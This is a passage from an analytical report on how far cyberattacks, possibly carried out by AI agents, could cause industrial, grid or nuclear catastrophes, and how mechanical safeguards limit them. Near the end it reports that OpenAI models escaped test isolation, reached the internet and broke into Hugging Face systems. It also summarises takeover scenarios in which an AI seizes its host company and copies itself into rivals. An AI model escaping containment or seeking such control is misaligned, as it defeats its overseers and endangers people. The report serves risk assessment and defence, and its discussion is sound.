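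The fix was also mechanical. Each customer's meter in the replacement network has a regulator with its own protection against high pressure, so a fault in the main is very unlikely to affect many homes at once.

### How much has to go wrong

Bhopal is the best evidence that a single plant can cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards listed in its documents may not be working. But such disasters are very rare. The United States has thousands of sites that handle dangerous materials. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called Texas City the country's worst industrial accident since 1990, and that accident killed fewer than 50 people.

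Several things usually have to go wrong together for an accident to become a disaster. At Bhopal, a contaminated tank became a disaster because the refrigeration was off, the flare was dismantled, the scrubber was inadequate and thousands of people lived next to the plant. At Buncefield, both the gauge and the independent switch had to fail. The Merrimack Valley accident is the exception, since a single omission in a work plan defeated both regulators. The NTSB afterwards recommended protecting such gas networks against any single mistake or equipment failure.

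But the rarity of disasters is weaker evidence that few plants are in a dangerous condition. Texas City had at least eight serious releases from the same stack system between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the vapour could have exploded if it had met a flame or spark. The refinery was therefore vulnerable for at least 11 years before the fatal accident. In December 2005, after the Texas City disaster, a tower at another BP refinery overfilled when a newly installed level instrument failed.

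A plant can stay in this state for years because the last failure needed for a disaster does not happen. An attacker who could cause that failure would not have to wait for it. There are probably more plants where one more failure could be disastrous than the number of past disasters suggests, but we cannot estimate how many from these investigations. The layer-of-protection calculation does not help if engineers assume a safeguard has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it has been switched off for months.

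### Commands and conditions already present

An attacker could have caused some of the failures in these accidents through a computer, but others were physical conditions that would already have had to exist.

| Accident | What false commands or readings might produce | What had to be there already |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Loss of cooling and alarms, at a plant with computerised controls | Dismantled flare, undersized scrubber, homes next to the plant |
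| Texas City | Overfilling and a misleading level reading | No flare, occupied trailers nearby |
| Buncefield | A misleading level reading and no alarm | Independent switch out of action |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya | A harmful power setting | Fatigued bolts, a crowded turbine hall |
| Merrimack Valley | Nothing from the control centre | Both sensing pipes attached to an abandoned main |

A cyberattack could therefore have supplied an important part of the cause of four of the accidents, but probably not the whole cause of any. This limits what an attacker can do at a well-maintained site. A turbine with sound bolts would probably have survived the command that preceded the disaster at Sayano-Shushenskaya, and a working independent switch at Buncefield could have closed the pipeline's valves despite the false reading on the screen.

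The distinction is less reassuring where the physical condition is permanent. At Bhopal the shantytowns had stood beside the plant for years, and the stack at Texas City had never had a flare. Company engineers had repeatedly proposed replacing such stacks, so an intruder with the refinery's documents could have learned about the problem. At Buncefield, by contrast, staff had not entered the gauge's repeated failures in the defect log, and nobody there understood what the padlock was for. Stolen records would have made the depot look better protected than it was, which might have put an attacker off.

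Installing a missing safeguard does not always create a barrier to hackers. An automatic shutdown would have helped at Texas City, and HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* describes new British standards for automatic shutdown and for preventing overfilling, but a computerised shutdown can itself be hacked.

The distance between people and a hazard, and the quantity of dangerous material on site, are harder to tamper with. If the trailers at Texas City had stood well away from the unit, the explosion might have killed nobody, whatever caused it. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development notes that methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate product at Bhopal and that the plant should not have stored so much of it. The company could also have made the same insecticide through a less toxic intermediate, at a higher cost.

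### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power stations need separate treatment because they contain radioactive material and many older ones still have protection systems that do not run on computers. *An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks* (Choi, Gallagher and Harry, 2020), a University of Maryland study, reports that owners in Japan, Europe and the United States have commonly replaced the ordinary controls with digital ones but kept analogue equipment for safety functions such as shutting down the reactor. They kept the analogue equipment largely to avoid the cost and regulatory uncertainty of replacing it, so its resistance to hackers is partly a side effect.

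This protection is becoming less common. Newer reactors, including some in China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates, rely entirely on digital systems. Some older plants have also adopted digital equipment. Oconee in the United States did so for some safety functions in 2011.

More than 20 cyber incidents, some of them accidental, have occurred at nuclear facilities since 1990. In 2003 a computer worm spreading across the internet reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and blacked out a safety display for almost five hours, though an analogue printer still gave operators the readings. Computer network problems shut down reactors at Browns Ferry in 2006 and Hatch in 2008, but neither incident appears to have been an attack.

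Choi and colleagues think such incidents have given the US industry false confidence that a reactor would shut down before hackers could damage its core, so that an attack could only interrupt electricity generation. They argue that a coordinated attack might also prevent the shutdown. This objection is serious for reactors with digital protection, but weaker where the shutdown system is analogue and separate from the network.

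To compare systems, they propose a vulnerability score that multiplies the digital share of each part:

score = (1 − n₁) × (1 − n₂) × (1 − n₃) …

Here n is the share of a part that is not digital. The score is 1 if every part is fully digital and 0 if any part has no digital components. It is a useful reminder to look for analogue backups, but it is not the probability that an attack will succeed. The printer at Davis-Besse reduces the score to 0, although a printer can only inform operators. An overspeed trip on the centrifuges at Natanz also reduces it to 0, although it would not have stopped the attackers from slowing the rotors.

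The study also describes a hypothetical attack on a reactor's cooling system. Operators could probably manage an attack on the digital controls alone, because they would notice it and send someone to override the controls by hand. If the attackers also falsified the control room's displays, radioactive coolant might escape the containment, harming workers and contaminating land outside the plant. Choi and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is or how many people it would hurt, so the example does not show that a hacker could cause a nuclear catastrophe.

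They recommend mechanical limits, analogue backups and equipment that can physically withstand misuse. For the cooling system, they would take the relevant valves off the digital network and have a worker operate them by hand, which is practical because the plant uses them only about once every two years. They warn that such procedures may be the weakest protection, since people make mistakes. But with the valves off the network, an intruder would have to deceive the worker instead of sending a command.

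## Attacks on many sites at once, and the harm done by shutdown

A software worm can spread around the world in hours because millions of computers run the same program with the same flaw. The worm that reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2003 spread this way, though nobody had designed it for one. An attacker who wanted to damage machinery at many plants could not rely on a single shared program, because no two plants are quite alike.

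*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, explains how differences between American power stations would hamper an attack on many of them. Generators, control software and each company's settings vary, so an attack on one weakness succeeds only where that weakness exists. In the report's scenario, a group gets into the control systems of more than 100 sites, but protective relays stop the attack at 57 percent of them.

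The first successful attack also warns operators at other sites. Lloyd's argues that if attackers damaged generators one after another over several days, operators would notice after losing two or three and take the rest offline. The attackers therefore have to prepare every site in secret and strike them all together, and each extra site gives defenders another chance to discover the plan.

Suppose staff at any one site have a 1 percent chance of finding the intruder in a given month. An intruder at one site has a 94 percent chance of staying hidden for six months. At 100 sites, the chance that nobody finds anything is

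0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 400. The 1 percent is invented, and the sum assumes that one discovery warns every other site, which may be too hopeful. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few companies notice odd traffic, take it for a fault, wipe the machines and tell nobody.

These obstacles matter much less if the attacker only wants to interrupt operations. The hackers who disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 did not need to know much about any one of them.

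### What AI and shared equipment could change

AI agents could do much of the work of coordinating attacks on many targets, which GovAI's researchers saw as the main obstacle to a very costly grid attack. In AISI's hardest simulated network, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost about $168,000 and take less than a day in parallel, compared with 21 months one after another. Lloyd's estimated in 2015 that an attack on 50 generators would cost several million dollars. The two costs aren't directly comparable, because AISI's runs ended in an office network that wasn't connected to a plant, but they suggest that labour may soon stop being the main constraint.

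Speed also helps attackers stay hidden. If preparation took a week instead of six months, the chance of going unnoticed at all 100 sites would rise from 1 in 400 to nearly 4 in 5. But this assumes hurried agents are no easier to notice than patient human intruders. Copies of the same model would also tend to leave similar traces and make similar mistakes, so defenders who caught one would know what to look for elsewhere.

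Shared equipment may matter more than cheap labour in attacks on many sites. When a few manufacturers supply thousands of sites and manage the equipment remotely, an intruder who takes over one manufacturer's management system can reach all the sites it manages without breaking into each one, though what the equipment controls may still differ from site to site.

### A thousand sites

Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 hazardous plants. At each one, the attacker has a 0.3 chance of gaining control and, having done so, a 0.3 chance of driving the process into a dangerous state. The remaining protection then fails one time in a hundred. All these inputs are invented. The expected number of explosions or toxic releases is

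1,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.9

or about one. If a single shared flaw defeats the protection everywhere, the last factor becomes 1, and the attacker can expect 90.

The 0.01 can describe two very different situations. It might mean that each plant's protection fails for its own reasons, such as a rusted valve. Or it might mean that there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats every plant's protection, which otherwise always works. The average number of releases is the same, but the risk is not:

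| | Separate failures | One possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of releases | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of no release | 41% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.2% | 1% |
| Typical number in the worst 1 percent of cases | 4 or 5 | 90 |

If failures at different sites are independent, an attacker who targets many sites will probably cause a release somewhere, but almost certainly not dozens. A shared flaw makes the failures happen together, so the attack usually achieves nothing but occasionally causes a disaster.

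An attacker who looks for a shared flaw can also raise the chance of having one. If that chance is q, and the protection otherwise fails one time in a hundred, the expected number of releases is

90 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.01)

At q = 0.1, this is nearly 10, of which nine come from the shared flaw. When q is much above 1 percent, random failures add little to the total.

The possibility of attacks on many sites at once is a strong argument for mechanical protection. Safety computers from the same manufacturer may run the same software, so one flaw could disable many of them. Relief valves rust independently, and no software flaw can hold them shut. But they can still share a design error. If a company copied an undersized relief system, like the one at Louisville, to 20 plants, all 20 would have inadequate relief.

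Ninety explosions as deadly as the one at T2 Laboratories, which killed four people, would kill 360, far more than the catastrophe threshold. This total assumes that the attacks happen at the same time. If one explosion came a day before the others, many owners would probably shut down their plants as a precaution, which would save lives there but also stop production.

### When shutdown is the aim

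A safety instrumented system (SIS) prevents an explosion by shutting the plant down. It therefore gives no protection against an attacker who wants a shutdown, and may even cause one. The same is true of a mechanical overspeed trip, which protects the turbine from damage but stops it generating power.

Owners may also shut down a plant whose controls no attacker has reached. In 2021, criminals crippled part of the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest petrol pipeline in the United States. According to Ginter, writing for Dakota Digital Academy, managers closed the pipeline for six days because they were not confident that the intruders would stay out of its controls. This may well have been the right choice, given the damage a pressure wave can do to a pipeline.

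Protective shutdowns can also spread. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power within about 90 seconds. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the voltage rose and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when electricity is short but does not reduce excess voltage.

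None of the causes ENTSO-E identified was a cyberattack. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some protective devices reacted too early. But even correctly set devices protect a generator by disconnecting it from the grid, so protecting each machine can cut off electricity to more than 50 million people.

### The Lloyd's blackout

In the Lloyd's scenario, the attackers disable the protection of 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and push them out of step with the grid, as in the Aurora test. Some of the generators catch fire, and an explosion destroys one gas turbine plant. The grid collapses across 15 states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without power. Operators restore power to about half the area within three days, but some places wait two weeks.

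The attackers damage about 7 percent of the region's 676 generators of more than 100 megawatts. Lloyd's calculated that a sudden loss of some 18,000 megawatts, a little under 10 percent of peak demand, could start a cascade. Attackers could therefore black out a region without destroying most of its power stations, but they would have to succeed at dozens of sites at once because the grid can easily replace the output of a single generator.

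Lloyd's estimates that its blackout scenario would cost the US economy $243 billion over five years, and more than $1 trillion in a version with 100 damaged generators and a longer outage. The lower figure falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It is far higher than GovAI's estimate of $100 billion for an attack that leaves 100 million people without power for a week, mostly because the two estimates count different things. The average person in the Lloyd's scenario loses power for 3.78 days, so the direct loss of business revenue, $60.9 billion, is about $170 per person per day. GovAI's figures imply about $140.

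Little of this money represents physical destruction, the only loss that counts towards the $1 billion threshold used here. Repairs to the damaged generators alone would exceed that threshold if they averaged more than $20 million per generator.

Few people are hurt when the generators fail. More are hurt later by heat in nursing homes, failed hospital generators, traffic accidents and spoiled food. Water pumps stop, so drinking water runs short. A week into the outage, a chemical plant whose backup generator has broken releases a dangerous compound into the local water supply, and 10,000 people need treatment. Elsewhere, sewage contaminates the water supply of two million people.

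A shutdown in one place can cause a release in another, as in the example of the chemical plant. Valves that move to a safe position when they lose power guard against some such accidents, but pumps, scrubbers and refrigeration need electricity to work.

### Deaths in Texas and Spain

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid and left millions of people without power in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths. According to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022), 161 people died of cold, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, and 25 because of existing illnesses, including some whose dialysis or oxygen treatment was interrupted by the outage. Another 22 died on dangerous roads, which could have happened without a power cut.

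The true toll was probably higher, because the state health department counted only deaths that a medical certifier had linked to the storm. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in Texas in the worst week with the number normally expected and estimated that the storm had killed 702 people (range 426 to 978). The researcher Ariel Karlinsky put the figure at 814 in HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Karlinsky attributes most of these deaths to the outage, because neighbouring states also had bad weather but kept their power and saw no similar rise in deaths.

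That comparison is good evidence, though it cannot completely separate the effect of the cold from that of the power cut. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* made a closer comparison, between 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water and others in the state. It found that the loss raised mortality by 0.13 percentage points, or about 13 extra deaths per 10,000 residents. Even by the official count, the Texas storm killed almost five times as many people as the threshold for a catastrophe.

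The Iberian blackout affected more people but killed fewer. It lasted about ten hours in mild weather, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (range 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the next two days. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

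This estimate is much less certain than the official toll in Texas. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), found 147 extra deaths, but this was not statistically significant. The increase also disappeared when Konstantinoudis and Riou looked at the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

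Past blackouts can be used to roughly estimate the additional deaths in the Lloyd's scenario. At the usual US death rate of about 9 per 1,000 people a year, about 2,300 of 93 million people die each day, or 8,700 in 3.78 days. Spain's increase of 2.4 percent would add about 210 deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a 25 percent increase in non-accidental deaths during the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which would add about 2,200. Either increase would be a catastrophe, and the higher one would also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A two-week outage could be worse than these estimates, because hospitals and phone networks would run out of fuel for their backup generators.

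### What decides the length of an outage

Repairs are the slowest part of recovery. A wrecked steam turbine takes nine to twelve months to replace, and large transformers can also take a long time because manufacturers usually build them to order. Spare parts help only if they fit, and the replacement compressors at the Israeli food plant did not.

However, a blackout can end before the repairs are finished. In the Lloyd's scenario, engineers need about a year to finish the repairs and remove the malware, but everyone has power again within weeks. More than 90 percent of the large generators still work, so operators can supply most people and ration electricity when demand is high. Lloyd's also thinks engineers could eventually repair most of the damaged generators, because completely destroying large numbers of them through software is hard.

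The two-week delay in parts of New York happens mainly because the power companies are reluctant to reconnect the undamaged generators until they know what wrecked the other 50. An attacker can therefore prolong an outage by leaving operators unsure which computers to trust, even where the machinery is undamaged.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with a few "black-start" units that can start without outside power. Each unit supplies a small island of the grid, and operators gradually enlarge the islands and join them. Spain had eight islands running within three hours of the blackout, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

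Even this fast recovery had problems. Some black-start units failed to start, and several local distribution companies had trouble communicating with major grid users. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, one of the investigation's leaders called the recovery "quite rapid" but wanted telecommunications that work for at least 24 hours without grid power and more tests of black-start equipment. Spain and Portugal had advantages that an attack might remove. Their power stations were largely intact, operators had no reason to distrust their computers, and the French grid still had power.

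Manual control can shorten an outage, as it did in Kyiv in 2016, but it can also be too slow to prevent one. Spain's operators had to switch on some of the equipment that lowers the grid's voltage by hand, and when the voltage surged they did not have time to connect what was still off. Automating these controls, which heise online reports as a lesson of the investigation, would better protect the grid against sudden faults, but staff would still need to be able to run it by hand after a cyberattack.

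### Solar inverters

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. A rooftop inverter also has to shut down before it overheats. If its section of the grid loses power, it has to stop feeding the lines, because repair workers may be touching them. Ginter explains that in the latest models, software controls all of these functions and the inverter is connected to the internet. If a hacker disabled the safety shutdown, the inverter could overheat and might set fire to the building.

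Software-only protection is more worrying in a mass-produced device than in a single plant, because the same software may run on a great many roofs. One roof fire is not a catastrophe, but if a million inverters shared a flaw and one in 1,000 caught fire, there would be 1,000 fires. These numbers are invented, and Ginter does not estimate what share would burn.

The more widely discussed danger is to the grid. pv Europe reports that twelve manufacturers held 85 percent of the world market for inverters in 2023. Many keep remote access to the inverters they have sold. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar trade association SolarPower Europe, found that a targeted attack on 3 gigawatts of inverters could have significant effects on Europe's grid. That is about 600,000 5-kilowatt rooftop systems, and more than a dozen manufacturers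 each control more than that.

A hacker could therefore attack 600,000 sites by breaking into one company's management system. AI models have done best at breaking into this kind of network. A manufacturer under pressure from its government could carry out the same attack without hacking anything.

In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), a question to the European Commission, the Dutch politician Bart Groothuis warns that six Chinese manufacturers could shut down Europe's grid remotely. He points out that they control more than 219 gigawatts of inverters in Europe, while Spain's grid collapsed after losing 2.2 gigawatts.

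The size of a power loss does not settle what will happen to the grid, so the comparison with Spain is misleading. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped together and the European grid lost 2.66 gigawatts, more than Spain did, without a blackout. Spain's grid collapsed because its voltage was already close to the upper limit and each disconnection pushed it higher. SolarPower Europe is more worried about sudden voltage swings than about lost electricity, and says it is unclear how well the grid's defences would cope. The detailed results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

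Krejsa, who knows the cyber threats to the US power system well, is less worried, arguing in IT Brew (2026) that inverters, management software and dispatch tools form layers that can act as "fire breaks" before an intrusion threatens the grid. This is convincing for an attack that starts with a single panel, but less so for one that starts in the management software. In any case, the attackers in Poland left the solar farms' inverters alone.

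Ginter's remedy, a separate safety processor, should prevent the fires. It may not prevent a mass switch-off, because the design still accepts stop commands from the grid, and a hacked inverter might receive a false one. A limit on how many inverters one company can command at once would address that problem better. SolarPower Europe recommends something similar for companies outside the EU, and IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Lithuania already restricts remote control.

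### Sceptics and their critics

In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, James Lewis dismisses most such scenarios because people have predicted a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s and there has never been one. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko goes further, arguing that the world is doing well despite poor security and that cybersecurity is therefore "not very important". Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepts that there has been no catastrophe so far but worries that this will change as computers control more of the physical world. In Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* (2020), a control systems specialist objects that peacetime attacks are a poor guide to what a state would do in a war.

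Lloyd's is the only one of these sources that gives a probability. It calls its scenario improbable but places it within the 1-in-200-year risks that insurers must be able to survive. That figure measures how rare a blackout of that size is, whatever its cause, rather than the chance of an attack. The Cambridge researchers matched the three versions of the scenario to power losses that accidents or weather might cause once in 50, 100 or 200 years. Lloyd's members also sell insurance against such losses.

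The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than Lewis and Odlyzko suggest. If an attack like the one in the Lloyd's scenario had a 1 in 50 chance each year, the chance of seeing none in the 11 years since 2015 would still be 80 percent. The record is good evidence against the predictions that such attacks would be common, but it is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 5,000.

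## Whether greater intelligence gets round physical limits

The attackers in the public record were people, some helped by AI models, and many knew little about the plants they broke into. An AI that understood chemistry, control engineering and software better than any human team would not have that weakness. It would still have to act through the sensors, valves and motors connected to the plant's computers, and people disagree about how much that would limit what it could do.

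### Learning from failure

Bryan Cantrill (2023), in *Intelligence is not Enough*, argues that engineering takes much more than intelligence. Cantrill co-founded Oxide, a company that designed a new server computer largely from scratch, and much of the talk is about what went wrong. At first, the processor would not start, though its power supply looked fine and the chip maker's testing tool found no fault. After several weeks, the engineers discovered that a voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but never sending the processor a message to confirm it. Later, some of a network chip's connections kept failing until the engineers reset the chip twice. The start-up software in older computers had included the second reset for years, but Oxide had written its own software and left it out.

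In Cantrill's experience, the documentation could be wrong and the fix was often something that should not have worked, so even a brilliant mind reasoning from the documents would never have suggested it. The team succeeded through resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity. Cantrill concludes that AI can be useful to engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously".

Cantrill's argument is about an AI that would have to invent weapons, but it also applies to industrial attacks because plants behave in ways their drawings don't show. The mistakes that exposed Triton and spoiled part of the Kyiv attack are the sort of failure Cantrill means. Stuxnet's developers seem to have avoided such mistakes by testing on a working copy.

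Liron Shapira (2025) completely disagrees with Cantrill in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*. The natural reply to Cantrill is that persistence, curiosity and teamwork are abilities too, and an AI could have them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, that intelligence is a natural phenomenon with no mystical human ingredient.

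The evidence since 2023 favours Shapira on persistence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that an AI answering an ordinary question may now plan its research, carry it out and work through the errors it meets. One of the models in Booz Allen's mock factory altered the wrong operator screen, detected the mistake and found the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra kept working for hours on AISI's hardest network. Teamwork may not be much of an obstacle either, if copies of a model can divide the work.

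In *Okay, Doomer*, an earlier podcast episode, Cantrill and Leventhal wanted to see AIs help with difficult hardware before anyone worried about being replaced. Forescout's experiment with a PLC comes fairly close to that test, and the older Claude models it used still needed a lot of human help.

An AI acting only through a network cannot physically inspect or repair hardware. Cantrill's slides describe five failures. The engineers traced two of them, the missing reset and a case of corrupted data, by examining what the software was doing. Two others required physical work. Someone had to sacrifice a working network card to find a wrongly chosen resistor, and look at a circuit board to see that the factory had fitted the wrong part. The processor that would not start was fixed in software, but the search for the fix included wiring up pins on the chip.

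An attacker working remotely can do only the software part of this, and has less room for error than Oxide had. Suppose each failed experiment at a plant has a 5 percent chance of alerting the staff. The chance of staying unnoticed through n failures is

0.95ⁿ

which is about 8 percent after 50 failures and 77 percent after five. The 5 percent is invented, but the comparison suggests how greater intelligence would help. It would let the attacker learn more from each experiment, or rehearse more of the attack in a simulation, and so need fewer attempts on the real plant.

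Cantrill also repeats his daughter's remark that an AI "has no arms or legs". This is a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI must manufacture something, but a much weaker one to cyberattacks on plants, because a plant already has pumps, burners and motors that respond to electronic commands. An intruder is still limited by what that equipment can do, and can open a valve connected to a controller but not one with only a handwheel.

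### From intelligence to power

The writer David Chapman objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that superintelligence would bring extraordinary powers. Chapman thinks people who write about AI risk usually take this for granted and rarely examine which powers it would bring or how. They may argue that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so something smarter still would be more powerful than humans. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that changed this accumulated over the past few thousand years, apparently through culture rather than any rise in innate intelligence. Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), a podcast episode on Chapman's work, suggests studying what the best scientists do before predicting what a superintelligent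 AI might do.

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. But Grace guesses that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with each other, which would give them much of what made humans powerful.

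For an attack on a plant, the gap between intelligence and power is narrower than Chapman's argument suggests, because the attacker does not have to invent a technology. Other people have already built the reactor and filled it. Grace observes that whoever owns a factory benefits from the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that work down. The same is partly true of an intruder, who can run a pump without knowing how to design one. But the builders also made some of the equipment itself limit the danger, for example by using a thick pipe or a small dosing pump, and this restricts an intruder even if the intruder doesn't know about it.

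*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also takes enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety. That capacity includes physical power, which intelligence alone does not provide.

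Greater intelligence mainly improves an intruder's decisions. In the heated vessel from the start of this report, the intruder can sense only what the instruments measure and act only through the burner and the networked valves. If the relief valve can release gas faster than the burner can generate it, the intruder cannot raise the pressure further, however well it plans its use of the burner. A cleverer intruder might find a different goal that it can achieve with the same burner and valves.

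Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. This fits the attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, in which hackers locked operators out without running the waterworks themselves. Causing an explosion usually requires a working control loop, but causing a simple shutdown does not. Extra intelligence therefore matters less for a shutdown, unless the attacker has to coordinate many of them.

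### Devices with nothing to outwit

Greater intelligence also gives no advantage in some contests. Grace's example is noughts and crosses, in which no player can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Forcing a sound, correctly sized relief valve to stay shut by sending commands has no headroom, because the valve receives no commands.

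Some computers come close to this. A small device can run a single program from memory that nobody can rewrite over a network, accept only short messages in a fixed format and ignore everything else. Its security depends on how much an attacker can control, which is very little. The separate safety processor that Ginter proposes for solar inverters could work this way. But the owner cannot correct the program remotely either, so someone has to visit the device to fix any mistake in it.

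Redundant computers add another barrier. Some attacks exploit the physics of a chip. In one known as Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that data in a neighbouring part changes. The attacker generally has to know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target without interruption and avoid crashing it. If three computers compare their answers, the attacker also has to produce the same wrong answer in at least two of them at the same moment. Suppose the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this in any one computer. The voting formula for three sensors gives

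3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million.

Those odds assume that the computers fail separately. Voting doesn't catch a bad instruction that all three accept or a mistake in a program that all three run, so an attacker who uses either doesn't need luck. The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh had three sets of electronics, and the intruders still planted Triton in them. Voting protects well against random faults and attacks that depend on chance, but much less well against an attacker who has permission to change the program.

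Ordinary software barriers have also failed against AI models. According to the Financial Express article *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to isolate them during a test in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident involved no industrial equipment. It is a good reason to distrust isolation that depends on complicated software, but it is little evidence of how well a unidirectional gateway, which relies on hardware, would hold up.

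The best reply to the argument about springs is that an attacker can cause harm without defeating the spring. Many dangerous events, such as an overflow or a toxic overdose, involve no excess pressure. Marszal's reviewers found no mechanical safeguard against overheating in their reactor and had to add an analog circuit. An attacker could also choose a plant where the safeguards are digital, too small or out of order. Finding such a gap is an intellectual task, and greater intelligence could make an attacker much better at it.

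Computers already do some of this searching, as the planning program at Colorado State University did in its simulated plant. A more intelligent system could examine more combinations of events and consider hazards that the plant's engineers had missed. The engineers can run the same search, but they have to close every serious gap because an attacker needs only one.

### What a remote attacker cannot observe

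How far such a search gets depends on the facts available to it. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader who quotes this claim in a comment on Understanding AI thinks it overstates what intelligence alone can achieve.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, the example concerns a law of physics, which is the same everywhere. The second reaction at T2 Laboratories also followed from laws that hold everywhere, so a sufficiently good chemist might have predicted it from the ingredients. Better reasoning could therefore reveal some hazards that aren't in any stolen document.

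Whether a particular relief valve has rusted shut is a different kind of fact. In normal operation the valve stays closed, so a sound valve and a stuck one produce the same pressure readings. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what follows:

P(stuck | readings) = P(stuck) × P(readings | stuck) / P(readings)

If the readings are equally likely either way, the fraction on the right reduces to P(stuck), and the chance that the valve is stuck stays at its starting value, for example 1 in 100. No amount of intelligence can improve on this estimate, because the readings contain no information about whether the valve is stuck. Accurate maintenance records might. Otherwise, a remote attacker can find out only by raising the pressure until the valve should open, which is the attack itself. The owner, however, can remove the valve and test it on a bench.

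Before the accident at Sayano-Shushenskaya, an intruder who could read the vibration monitor might have guessed that the turbine was in poor condition. But before the accident at Buncefield, the depot's records would have misled even a very intelligent reader.

This kind of ignorance protects a plant only against an attacker who has to know that the attack will succeed. An attacker who is willing to fail, or who attacks many plants, can act on the odds, but those odds depend on the condition of the equipment. If 1 in 100 relief valves is stuck, an attacker who reasons perfectly but doesn't know which valves are stuck will still fail in 99 out of 100 attacks on vessels fitted with a suitable valve.

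### Catastrophes that need more than hacking

Most people who fear an AI catastrophe do not expect it to come from hacked refineries. Cantrill lists three concrete ways people imagine AI causing human extinction: nuclear weapons, a new bioweapon and molecular nanotechnology. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their warning with an AI that releases a seemingly mild virus. The virus causes hundreds of rare cancers, and humanity turns to the AI for a cure.

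*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on an online forum, describes a scenario in which hacking is only one stage. An AI quietly gains control of the company that hosts it, breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself in their systems. It then helps people automate the economy and their armies with robots. The robots, drones or a virus kill people only after that. The essay treats automating the economy as the hard part, because an AI that killed everyone earlier would have nobody to keep its power stations running. It uses Stuxnet mainly as an example of how false readings on a screen can hide what is happening.

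An argument that cyberattacks alone cannot kill most people, even if sound, therefore doesn't rule out these scenarios. A robot or a hired technician can turn a handwheel that can't be operated remotely, and relief valves don't protect against a biological virus. Someone could accept the whole case for mechanical safeguards and still consistently believe that AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe by other means.

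The same argument does weaken any scenario in which hacked plants do most of the killing. In the invented example of an attack on 1,000 plants, a flaw shared by all of them led to 90 explosions or releases. If each had killed as many people as the official toll at Bhopal, the total would be

90 × 3,787 ≈ 341,000

which would be one of the worst disasters in history, but about one in 24,000 of the world's population. Using the highest estimate for Bhopal, 25,000 deaths, raises the total to about 2.3 million. Both figures are far too high as forecasts, since very few plants hold so much toxic material beside so many homes. Extinction through plant hacking would need some further mechanism.

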